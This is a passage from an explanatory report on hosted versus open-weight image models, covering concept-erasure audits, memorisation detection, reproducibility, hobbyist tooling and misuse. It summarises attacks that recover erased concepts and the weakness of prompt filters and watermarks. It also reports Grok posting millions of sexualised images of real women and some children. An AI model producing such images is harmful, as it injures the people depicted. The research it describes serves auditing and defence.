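| Bicycle | 81–100% | 44% |
| Cat | 10–81% | 6% |
| Nudity | 48–77% | 6% |
| Seurat's style | 55–94% | 14% |
| Pikachu | 0–25% | 3% |
| Van Gogh's style | 0–15% | 0% |
| Monet's style | 0% | 0% |

These figures slightly overstate the method's success, because Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing where to intervene and the table reports the better result for each case. Some of the pictures also showed only a concept's texture or parts. A more basic problem is that the added entries come from the original model, so the edited model may be using them to draw a cat. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that a cat was still stored in the weights, but it shows that passing the usual test is weak evidence of removal.

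With a hosted model, the audit would stop at step 2. It might stop sooner, because a provider that has removed a concept has little reason to keep offering the original model for comparison. If the service doesn't draw cats, an outsider can't easily tell whether the developer changed the weights or blocked the word.

Removing a concept can also damage the rest of a model. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compares several methods for removing an artist's style. One of them, SAeUron, removed the target every time, but also removed 55% of other artists' styles and every unrelated object in the test. The paper's own method removed the target just as reliably, while removing 23% of the other styles and 3% of the unrelated objects. The team that developed this method also ran the comparison, so SAeUron might have done better with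 other settings. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that standard tests miss related concepts. Someone who removes "vehicle" also needs to check "car". Researchers could run these tests through an API, but only if the provider offered the models from before and after the edit.

### Detecting memorised training pictures

Image models occasionally reproduce a training picture almost exactly, which matters for privacy and copyright. The best-known study of this is by Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr and colleagues.

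The researchers began with the 160 million pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. Models are far more likely to memorise pictures that appear many times, so the researchers looked for near-duplicates and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures. They generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. Different seeds normally give different pictures, so if at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected the model had memorised a training picture. They then compared these pictures with the training set.

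A strict measure of distance confirmed 94 copies. The researchers found 13 more by looking through the 1,000 most suspicious pictures. The paper gives the total as 109, although 94 and 13 make 107. Most of the copied pictures had appeared at least 100 times in the training data, but the search concentrated on duplicates, so it provides little evidence about rarer pictures.

Generating the pictures and looking for repeats needed only black-box access, so researchers could do the same through an API, though at $0.009 an image it would cost about $1.6 million. Choosing the captions and confirming the copies required the training data. A service that rewrites prompts would probably also spoil the experiment, because the model might never receive the exact caption linked to the memorised picture.

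Keeping a model hosted doesn't stop it from memorising training pictures. A team could test Imagen, which Google had not released at the time, because it included Google researchers. They recovered 23 training pictures from the 1,000 most duplicated prompts, but couldn't print them beside the originals because the training set was private. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) later reported extracting training pictures from Midjourney v4, which was available only as a hosted service.

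Newer methods use the model's internal calculations and need far fewer pictures. *Broken Memories* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that memorisation makes these calculations numerically unstable in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its detector scored above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Correcting the process during generation added about a hundredth of a second per picture and left no memorised pictures in the test.

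*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) traces part of the cause of memorization to the text encoder. When a prompt is short, the encoder fills the empty positions with near-copies of the vector that marks the end of the text. The image network then gives too much weight to that vector, which increases the risk of copying training images. A customer who can send only a prompt could not see or change these vectors.

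Without internal access or training data, researchers have only a rougher way to check for copying. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) compared 2,500 generated pictures per model with 2,500 human-made ones. About 25 pictures per model would cross the threshold for a possible copy by chance. Fewer did, and none was a credible copy. But the comparison could not detect copies of pictures outside the 2,500 human-made ones, a tiny set compared with the 160 million used to train Stable Diffusion.

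### Why new papers still use old models

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted about 128 papers on diffusion models in 2022 and 2,101 in 2025 at the conferences and journals it covers. There seems to be no published count of how many of these used Stable Diffusion, FLUX or Qwen-Image, so the evidence on how much researchers depend on these models comes from broader surveys and individual papers.

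*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 522,248 papers from all fields that cited large pretrained models. Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists used or adapted had downloadable weights. Scientists adapted open models in 40% of cases and closed ones in 18%, which suggests the freedom to change a model matters to them. But image generators made up only 5.5% of the total, so these figures mostly describe other kinds of model.

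Researchers studying concept removal and memorisation still favour old models. Huang's team, Asthana and Belagiannis, and *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) all used Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2026. A September 2026 benchmark for removal methods, *eval-unlearn* (2026), leaves Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL to future work, although SDXL was already three years old.

The closure of leading models can't explain why researchers still use Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the newer SDXL, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image are all downloadable. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is small, its training data is known, and using it makes a new method easy to compare with older ones. Limited computing power is another likely reason, since most projects use between one and eight graphics cards, according to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025). Image researchers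 aren't unusual in using older models. Trišović and colleagues found that researchers in most sciences typically use models that are three to six years old.

Relying on old models still limits research, because findings may not hold on newer ones. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) reports that existing concept-removal methods perform much worse on SDXL-Turbo, which makes a picture in one to four steps instead of tens. In *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026), researchers tried to recover explicit content after removing it from FLUX.1. Their attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against every older method, and between 13.4% and 16.5% against the paper's own.

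Other methods transfer better between models. The method in *Robust Concept Erasure* removed 96.8% of target concepts from both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 3, and 93.2% from FLUX. Researchers could test this because all three models have public weights. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) similarly used groups of copied pictures already found in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to recognise fainter traces, such as a person's pose, in Stable Diffusion 3.5. For GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro, nobody outside OpenAI or Google can run the versions of these tests that need access to the model's internals.

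Funding may increase dependence on hosted models. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) studied 104,226 papers from all fields and found that those supported by company cloud or API credits used open weights less, while those supported by donated hardware or time on public supercomputers used them more. The credits may not be the cause, since researchers who already want a closed model are more likely to apply for them. Among papers from the Global South that engaged with such models, the share relying only on APIs rose from 0.4% to 10.0%.

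### Why hosted results are hard to explain or repeat

If a researcher asks a hosted service for 100 pictures of "a nurse" and 50 show men, the image network may be balanced, or a language model may have added "male" to half of the prompts before the network received them. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (Peinl, 2025) found that rewriting prompts made pictures from SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX more varied and less biased, with no change to the image models.

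*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) examined prompt rewriting in three hosted models: DALL-E 3, Imagen and GPT Image 1.5. DALL-E 3 translated every prompt into English and then rewrote it. Its API returned the rewritten prompt, so the researchers could study the rewriting separately from the image. They could include only services that returned this text, so they dropped xAI's after its API began returning an empty field around March 2026, even though the service still rewrote prompts.

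By December 2026 OpenAI and Google had shut down all three models in that study. Its data can still be useful, but nobody can rerun the prompts to check a surprising result. The same is true of part of *CAGE* (April 2026), which tested several generators on 400 prompts for educational diagrams. DALL-E 3 got 64% of the labels right, and OpenAI shut it down the following month.

Filters also remove some results from the sample. The prompt revision study retried refused prompts up to five times and left out those that never succeeded. If a filter blocks prompts about one culture more often than prompts about another, a comparison of the remaining pictures will be misleading. *CAGE* reports that filters sometimes rejected harmless anatomical diagrams.

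Open-weight developers change their models too, but researchers can keep the earlier version. In June and July 2026, Boogu (2026) published corrected weights for some of its image models under dated revision names, so researchers can cite the exact file they used. Its prompt rewriter is a separate, optional language model, so researchers can run the same test with and without it.

Nobody appears to have counted how many image studies have become impossible to repeat. For language models, *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli et al., 2026) examined 74,029 papers and found that 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, providers had shut down at least one of the closed models used in 34% of these papers, and all of those used in 1,348 papers. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version, so readers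 often can't tell which version a researcher tested, even when the service still exists. Researchers could avoid some of these problems by recording the model version and date and saving every prompt and image.

### What hosted access is good for

Researchers can answer some questions only by testing the systems that people use. *REALIS* (2026), a collection of pictures for testing AI-image detectors, covers 33 generators. It includes hosted ones such as GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro because, it says, most misuse comes from closed models. A detector tested only on Stable Diffusion might look reliable and then fail on the pictures that newspapers receive. Bias audits and blind preference votes also need only prompts and pictures, as long as their conclusions are about the whole service.

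*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models can also show that a task is possible. If a hosted image model labels a diagram of the heart correctly, researchers know the goal is realistic, even if they can't explain how the model does it.

Research-only weights are often enough for studying a network's internals. Nvidia published the decoder and the code for running Nemotron-Labs-Image along with the weights, according to 凤凰网科技. A university team could look for concepts inside that model, or try to remove one, without the right to sell its images. The team would still lack the training data, and many laboratories would struggle to provide the hardware.

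### Can a developer allow deeper access without publishing the weights?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests are too weak for a rigorous audit. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so they can find a fault but can't show that none exists. They also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. With the weights, they can use gradients to search for failures efficiently, or fine-tune the model to see whether a hidden ability returns.

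The work on concept removal supports this argument when a developer claims that a model can't do something. The results of Shi and colleagues suggest that a model may still be able to draw nudity even if the service never does so in 10,000 tests. The argument is weaker when the claim is about what customers receive, since they can't add anything to a hosted model's activations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that black-box results reflect how a system behaves in practice. An auditor who examined only the weights would miss the prompt rewriter and the filters, so a thorough audit of an image service needs both black-box access and access to the weights.

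Developers could let outsiders study a model closely without publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues suggest research APIs that would let outsiders run their own analysis on the developer's servers without copying the weights. Auditors could also write their tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one, or work in a secure room at the company. These arrangements would suit a planned audit better than open-ended research, where a student may want to try twenty ideas in a week. The developer would also decide who gets access and could end it later.

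Few such arrangements seem to cover image models. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program provides API credits, which can pay for more pictures but don't reveal activations or training data. Black Forest Labs offers private licences for its weights but aims them at companies. No major provider of hosted image models appears to have a public programme that gives independent researchers access to the internals of its flagship model. In the 2023 Imagen test, Google's own researchers could compare the pictures with private training data, which an ordinary API wouldn't allow. Outside scientists can't count on finding a co-author at the company they want to study.

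## What happens to hobbyists and the tools they share?

Hobbyists need a model's weights to build on it. When a successor is available only as a hosted service, they can use it but can't build on it, though everything they made for the older model still works. At the end of 2026, they were still training add-ons for SDXL, a model from 2023, and had also adopted several newer open-weight models. So far, Alibaba's decisions to withhold weights have affected hobbyists' choice of models more than whether they build on models at all.

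### How one model becomes many

Anima, a model for anime-style pictures, shows how hobbyists build on each other's work. Nvidia published the weights of its Cosmos 2 model, and CircleStone Labs developed Anima from it. A volunteer then trained AnimaYume, a full fine-tune of Anima, on their own dataset. In the forum post *Distilled v1.1 is live*, the volunteer describes version 0.4 as better at following prompts and imitating artists' styles, and says it fixes several faults in Anima. The volunteer had been too busy to test everything.

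Other people adapt the software. For example, *Forge Neo Region Detailer* is a free extension, still in an early version, that finds parts of a picture and repaints them one by one. Its developer wrote it mainly for Anima.

Most hobbyists who train anything train LoRAs. One forum post, *The mysterious science of LoRA training (sdxl)*, describes getting poor results from about 50 pictures of a character and says the best LoRAs often used 200 to 400. The post mentions a schedule of ten rounds, with each picture shown to the model ten times per round, so 50 pictures would be repeated to make 5,000 training examples.

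The finished files go to a sharing site, usually Civitai, where other people can download them or use them on the site's servers. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the site's change log, reports that in August 2026 Civitai removed a restriction that had kept more than a thousand published LoCons, a variant of LoRAs, out of its generator for Anima.

### SDXL after three years

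SDXL was a general-purpose model and not especially good at anime, so volunteers and small companies retrained it on large collections of illustrations. The best-known results are Pony Diffusion V6 XL, Illustrious and NoobAI, all from 2024. NoobAI is a fine-tune of Illustrious, so its users rely on the work of three successive developers, none of whom can take back files that people have already downloaded.

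All of them were still in use in November 2026. That month Civitai added a second engine, Kohya, to its training service. Kohya supports Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Pony, Illustrious, NoobAI, FLUX.1, Chroma and Anima. The change log doesn't include how many people train on each, but Civitai is unlikely to have done this work for models that nobody used. Volunteers were also still improving SDXL's training tools, and in May 2026 they added a way to train versions that repaint part of a picture.

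SDXL has also outlasted a policy change by its developer. On 31 July 2025 Stability AI banned sexually explicit content made with its models. According to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), the site responded by removing Stability AI's "Core Models" from its generator. But SDXL was in the generator in October 2026, when Civitai gave it six more picture shapes. This is probably because SDXL came out under an older licence, which the new policy didn't change.

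### Why add-ons don't move to a new model

The software can add a LoRA's correction to a weight matrix only if the two have the same dimensions. The widest layers in SDXL's image network have 1,280 channels, while FLUX.1's have 3,072, so the software can't add an SDXL correction to FLUX.1's weights.

Even when the sizes match, a LoRA can work poorly on a model it wasn't trained for. Pony, Illustrious and plain SDXL have the same structure, so a LoRA made for one will load on another. But its BA was trained to correct one particular W, and fine-tuning has changed W a lot in Pony and Illustrious. In September 2026, Civitai found that its new Training Studio had been training LoRAs for Illustrious and Pony on plain SDXL, so customers had paid for LoRAs fitted to the wrong weights.

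A hobbyist who wants to move a LoRA to another open-weight model therefore has to train it again, which is tedious but possible for anyone who has kept the training pictures. A forum digest, *r/StableDiffusion Daily Update (24h, 2026-03-19 JST)* (2026), lists a body-horror LoRA that its maker released in separate versions for FLUX.2 klein and SDXL.

Volunteers can't retrain a hosted successor unless the provider offers training. They can sometimes use reference pictures instead. FLUX 3 Image accepts up to ten on Civitai, which may be enough to keep a character's face and clothes consistent but probably can't replace a style LoRA trained on 400. Hobbyists also can't work together to improve a reference picture the way the maker of AnimaYume improved Anima.

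### The request for Wan 2.5

Alibaba's Wan video models had a large hobbyist following before the company stopped publishing the weights of its flagship versions. When Wan 2.2 came out in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Releases Wan2.2 to Uplift Cinematic Video Production* reported more than 5.4 million downloads of the earlier Wan models. By April 2026, Jordamøn put the total for Wan 2.1 and 2.2 at over 30 million. The two counts may not cover the same sites, and one person or program can download a file many times. Still, people evidently kept downloading the older versions after Wan 2.5 was released as a hosted model, since it was available for most of the months between the two counts.

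More than 100 developers upvoted a GitHub request for the Wan 2.5 weights, according to Jordamøn. That is far fewer than the 17,000 who had starred, or bookmarked, the Wan 2.2 code there, though few users of a model ever vote on such a request. MindStudio's *Wan 2.5*, a page by a company that sells access to the model, describes several Reddit threads with hundreds of upvotes, many from people waiting for a downloadable version.

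Alibaba didn't grant the request. On 20 August 2026, Atlas Cloud checked Alibaba's 27 official model pages on Hugging Face and six code repositories on GitHub, and found no version number above 2.2 (*Is Wan 3.0 Open Source?*, 2026). Versions 2.5, 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 had come out as hosted models. Atlas Cloud earns money from people who rent hosted models, but anyone can repeat its check in a minute.

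Alibaba still gives hobbyists who use Wan 2.2 new ways to control a video, but it charges for better video quality. In July 2026 it published Wan-Dancer, which makes a character dance to music. On 7 August, the day after the public test of Wan 3.0 began, it published Wan2.2-Animate-2, which transfers the movements in one video to a character in another. Both are under Apache 2.0. On 11 August another company, Lightricks, published the weights of LTX-2.5, a video model that also generates sound, which Wan 2.2 can't do.

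### Paid models inside a local program

ComfyUI began to offer hosted models in spring 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. About a week later it added ten more model families, including Google's Veo 2, Kling and Ideogram. Product Hunt's *ComfyUI Native API Nodes* (2025) dates that launch to 8 May.

A node is a box on ComfyUI's screen that does one job, such as loading a model. A partner node sends the prompt and any pictures to another company's server and passes the result to the next node. One workflow can draft a picture with SDXL on the user's own graphics card, send it to a hosted model for an edit, and enlarge the result locally.

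ComfyUI users pay in advance for jobs that partners run. *Partner Nodes* lists a Comfy account and a positive credit balance among the requirements. The developers don't refund unused credits. Some partners report the price only after finishing a job, so a job can cost more than the user has left. The user must then pay off the negative balance before running another.

The developers justified this by saying that creative people want the best result, including results from models that don't run locally. Users who tried the OpenAI node had immediately asked for more. The developers also promised that partner nodes would be optional and that ComfyUI itself would always be free and open source.

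ComfyUI charges the same price as each model's own API. Sacra's *ComfyUI Monetizes via API Margins* argues that the company still earns a margin on these calls and can therefore keep the local program free. That would be possible if the model companies sell to ComfyUI at a discount, but Sacra is an outside research firm and ComfyUI has not described its finances this way. If Sacra is right, people who pay for closed models are helping to maintain the program that runs the open ones. ComfyUI added another source of income in November 2025 with its hosted service, Comfy Cloud.

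Two readers commented under the launch announcement. Both disliked the new logo, and one also couldn't find the new nodes and thought the description made no sense. Neither objected to paid models, but two comments say nothing about what most users thought. The practical problems are better documented:

- A user who searched ComfyUI for "flux" found a free local node and a paid cloud node side by side, with nothing in the names to distinguish them. Twelve of the sixteen Comfy Cloud nodes had this fault. ComfyUI's developers renamed them in 2026.
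- When a provider had switched off its service, the program tried three more times before showing an error, and the error was unreadable. The developers fixed this too.
- Many people run ComfyUI on a powerful computer and open it from a laptop elsewhere in the house. The normal login for partner nodes doesn't work that way, so they need a separate account key.

Partner nodes also limit who can use a shared workflow. Hobbyists share workflow files as freely as LoRAs. A workflow that uses only open weights will run for anyone who has the models, but one with a partner node runs only for people with credits, and only while the provider keeps the model available. OpenAI shut down GPT-Image-1, the first model ComfyUI offered through a partner node, less than eighteen months after ComfyUI added it.

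### Who maintains Forge?

Hobbyists need a program to run the weights they download, and some of the most popular programs depend on one or two people. In 2022 many hobbyists started with Stable Diffusion WebUI, by a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111. Another developer, lllyasviel, later built Forge on top of it to make generation faster and use memory more efficiently.

Forge was never a very stable project. According to Incpak's summary of an announcement, lllyasviel turned it into a place for experiments, warned that updates would probably break most extensions, and advised people who needed stability to go back to the original program. Many people kept using Forge anyway. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, later counted 11,291 stars and 1,076 open reports and requests for Forge.

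Forge's licence, AGPL 3.0, lets anyone publish a modified version if they share its code, so other volunteers could carry on. The two best-known successors both come from one developer, Haoming02. According to Haoming02's *Stable Diffusion WebUI Forge*, Forge Neo continues the latest version from before lllyasviel "became too busy" and is meant to run the newest popular models. Forge Classic preserves the version from before the big changes and supports only SDXL and the first generation of Stable Diffusion. Hobbyists with large collections of SDXL LoRAs can stay with Classic, and those who want to try Anima can install Neo.

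Haoming02 was still changing the code in late April 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms. But Haoming02 could also become too busy, and someone else would then have to keep the program working with new graphics cards and Python versions. ComfyUI faces less of this risk because it has customers who pay, partly for hosted models.

### How Civitai pays its way

The biggest threat to Civitai, hobbyists' main sharing site, came from card payment processors. Civitai lets people download models, but it earns money from memberships and from Buzz, a currency that users spend to generate images or train LoRAs on its servers. Civitai (2025) later told its users that in January 2025 its payment processors had demanded that it remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai refused, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that card payments would stop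 on 23 May.

The effect on revenue was severe. The number of users buying Buzz fell 53%, from about 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September. Civitai tried taking gift cards and cryptocurrency in the meantime. In October 2025 it turned Civitai Green, previously a filtered view of the main site, into a separate site that had no sexual content and accepted card payments.

Civitai appears to have since reversed the arrangement. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026) reports that the site split in April 2026 and the full catalogue moved to civitai.red, where people could pay only in cryptocurrency. Sogni competes for Civitai's users, so it has a reason to make the change sound bad. But in its own change log, Civitai also treats civitai.com as the restricted site, checking descriptions there for mature content and sending visitors to civitai.red for the rest.

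Each month, Civitai sets aside part of the previous month's revenue for people who make models, so creators earn less when sales fall. It divides this pool among qualifying members in proportion to the Buzz each has "banked". Since 1 November 2026, the Buzz creators receive when other people generate pictures with their models has not counted towards the amount they can bank. Creators can also charge a fee for each picture made with a full fine-tune, and since November they can take commissions for custom LoRAs.

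Civitai's rules have become stricter. It has banned models of real people since May 2025. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the ban to payment companies and new laws. Since October 2026, the site has also refused uploads that copy another creator's model. It enforces some conditions from base models' licences too, for example by marking Ideogram 4.0 as unsuitable for mature content.

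Licences can let hobbyists do more on Civitai than on their own computers. For example, MiniMax's general licence for the H3 video weights excludes people in the EU, but Civitai's notice says the exclusion applies only to downloaded copies. A hobbyist in Germany can therefore train an H3 LoRA on Civitai's servers, but needs MiniMax's permission to use it with H3 at home.

Moving to another site may not help people who want to share adult models. Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted them in July 2025 under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Files outlast a site's ban because other people can upload their own copies elsewhere, but the creator loses the page where people found the model, along with its reviews and income.

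### APIs, old models or new ones?

There seems to be no survey of what hobbyists do when the successor to an open-weight model is released without open weights. Civitai's change log is the next best evidence, because the site supports both open-weight and hosted models and has to spend money on each one it adds. The table shows how the site handled some of these models in autumn 2026.

| Model | Public weights | In Civitai's generator | LoRA training on Civitai |
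|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, Pony, Illustrious and NoobAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anima | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | Yes | From October | Limited test in October |
| MiniMax H3-Image | Yes | From November | From November |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Yes | Limited test in October | – |
| GPT Image 2.5 | No | From September | No |
| FLUX 3 Image | No | By early October | No |
| GPT Image 1 | No | Removed in October | No |

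Hobbyists clearly use hosted models too, since Civitai keeps adding them, but these models can become unavailable. In October 2026 the site dropped Sora 2 because OpenAI had closed its API, and Imagen 4, which had not completed an image since August. It redirected requests for GPT Image 1 to GPT Image 1.5, which OpenAI closed soon afterwards. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight model from 2022, was still available for training.

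Civitai has supported some new open-weight models quickly. It was running FLUX 3 Image Klein the day after Black Forest Labs published it, and offered LoRA training for H3-Image within nine days of its release. But a month after Qwen-Image-2.1's weights came out, only a limited group of users could try it on the site. The model's research licence may be the reason, since Civitai would be using it commercially, though this isn't stated in the change log.

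Hobbyists who train LoRAs will probably stay with SDXL's descendants or move to newer open weights such as Anima, and use a hosted model when they only want a finished picture or video. Few can train a replacement for a missing base model themselves. In March 2026, one person trained an anime model, Nanosaur-250M, from scratch in two days on a single workstation card, but judging by its name, it has 250 million parameters, about a tenth as many as SDXL's image network.

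Video hobbyists have lost more because they have had fewer open alternatives and because Wan 2.2, the last flagship version they could download, was four versions behind Alibaba's newest by August 2026. Civitai added Wan 3.0 to its generator as a hosted model in late August 2026, but two weeks later it made MiniMax H3, a replacement with downloadable weights, the default for new video users.

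## Does hosting prevent misuse, and what does the law require?

A company can correct or switch off a model that it hosts, but not the copies of published weights that people already have. However, a provider may not use this control. At the start of 2026, the hosted chatbot Grok publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women in nine days. As for downloadable models, by the end of 2024 people had downloaded add-ons for imitating real people almost 15 million times from a single site.

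The best-documented misuse of image models is making sexual pictures of real people without their consent and pictures of child sexual abuse. Most of the new criminal law concerns these pictures.

### Which safeguards persist after publication

| Safeguard | On a hosted model | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Affects every picture | Persists, though fine-tuning can weaken it |
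| Checking prompts and pictures | The provider decides | Whoever runs the model decides |
| Banning accounts | Possible | Possible only at download sites and third-party hosts |
| Keeping logs | Possible | None on a private computer, unless its owner keeps them |
| Watermarks and labels | The provider can add them to every picture | Usually depend on the software around the model |
| Withdrawing the model | Takes effect at once | Doesn't affect existing copies |

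Filtering the training data is the most durable of these, because it changes what the weights contain. A model trained without explicit pictures generates them badly. But a model can combine subjects it learned separately, so removing only illegal pictures isn't enough. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, therefore advises developers to keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual material in training. Filtering does little to protect a particular person's likeness, which someone can add later with a LoRA.

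Hosted services can more easily update their checks on prompts and images, but those checks can still be weak, as Amazon's Titan's were for some protected material. With downloaded weights, the filter is normally a separate program, and users can leave it off even if the licence requires it.

Open-weight models on public servers can be just as poorly protected. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by AI Forensics, a European watchdog group. Seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman when plainly asked, and only 3% of tools had any moderation. These tools run online, so somebody could have added a filter or switched them off.

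Watermarks can help people identify generated pictures, but they don't prevent harmful ones, and a picture without a watermark may still come from a model. A visible label is easy to understand, but editing the picture can easily remove it. Metadata, which is text stored in the image file, often disappears when a website saves a new copy. An invisible watermark changes the pixels slightly and survives ordinary handling better, but only a matching detector can read it. Researchers have also trained a model's decoder to add watermarks, so that downloaded copies of the model mark their pictures by default, though later training may weaken the marks.

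Removing a file from a download site makes it harder to find, but other copies can remain available. Runway, which had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted its Hugging Face page in August 2024. Another copy stayed on the site, and the model still had more than 3 million downloads a month there when researchers from the Oxford Internet Institute checked.

### Downloadable models of real people

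In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the publicly available models for imitating real people. For ethical reasons, they generated no pictures and relied on the models' names, tags and descriptions.

They began with every model on Civitai that its maker had tagged "Celebrity". These 34,439 models, 80% of them LoRAs, had been downloaded 14,908,183 times since November 2022. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which uploaded 975.

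They then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 fairly popular variants of Stable Diffusion and FLUX. The table shows how many imitated an identifiable person.

| Base model | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| FLUX | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

Women were the subjects of 96% of these models. The two sites' percentages aren't fully comparable, because the researchers counted only LoRAs on Civitai but included other kinds of model on Hugging Face.

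It is harder to tell how many people wanted sexual pictures. Makers had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 46 "nsfw", but Civitai's rules against sexual pictures of real people gave them a reason to avoid explicit tags. Some downloaders, though, may have wanted harmless fan art. The study is therefore good evidence that likenesses of real women were easy to get without the women's consent, but weaker evidence of how people used those likenesses.

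The number of new celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then 44.3% of new FLUX LoRAs on Civitai imitated a real person. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to FLUX's better pictures and to easier training, which could require as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card. They don't compare the jump with Civitai's overall growth, so some of it may reflect that growth. Still, it is the best available evidence that a better downloadable model can increase this kind of misuse even when people can already download older ones.

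The study also suggests that download sites can enforce rules that they take seriously. Civitai prohibited photorealistic depictions of children, and the researchers found no models designed to make them. The site had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models made for child abuse imagery. At the time, it had no clear rule against models of real adults and hosted tens of thousands of them. It banned them in May 2025, after the period covered by the study's data.

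### What the Internet Watch Foundation finds

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. According to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before.

Children are also reporting more fake sexual images of themselves. According to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, a British removal service received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software, so the increase doesn't measure AI use alone.

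Both figures cover only material that somebody found or reported. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* adds that its counts don't necessarily represent separate children, because some offenders make large sets of images of one child. The totals also can't show how much came from downloaded weights, because a picture rarely reveals which model produced it.

In May 2024 the US Justice Department announced charges against a Wisconsin man accused of using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, to make thousands of sexually explicit images of children. He allegedly generated the images without any check and then sent some through Instagram, a hosted service. Investigators found him only after Instagram reported messages from his account.

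### Grok

Grok belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, X users could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to change it. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) quotes requests such as "put her in a bikini". Grok then posted the result publicly, often where the person in the photograph could see it.

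Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Three groups estimated how many were sexual:

- The New York Times ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images. One looked for women and the other for sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They conservatively put the share at 41%, or 1.8 million.
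- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images posted over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the result as 12,995 sexualised images of adults or children, which scales up to about 3 million.
- AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images. It found people in minimal clothing in 53%, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. That is about 43% of all the images, close to the newspaper's figure.

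The Center defined sexualized images broadly, counting swimwear as sexual, and did not look at the prompts. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center's total therefore mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures that Grok generated from text. This means the three million images can't be read as three million victims.

The estimate for children needs even more care. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. With so few cases, chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes about age. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports this as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, but the figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and the Center's definition of sexualised is not the legal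 one.

X limited Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 January, and the number of pictures fell sharply. The following week it blocked requests to put real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but produced leotards, and that its separate app and website still made sexual content in private. xAI could have imposed the same limits before the feature went public. According to Vergnolle, xAI's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025.

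Several countries temporarily blocked Grok, while other regulators opened investigations that have moved slowly. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal case a week later. It could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app, because the Online Safety Act mostly covers search engines and services where users share material with each other. By October the case was still open, but Ofcom had narrowed it to illegal content after X fixed a separate problem with age checks (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission began its own investigation on 26 January and had not reached a decision by early December.

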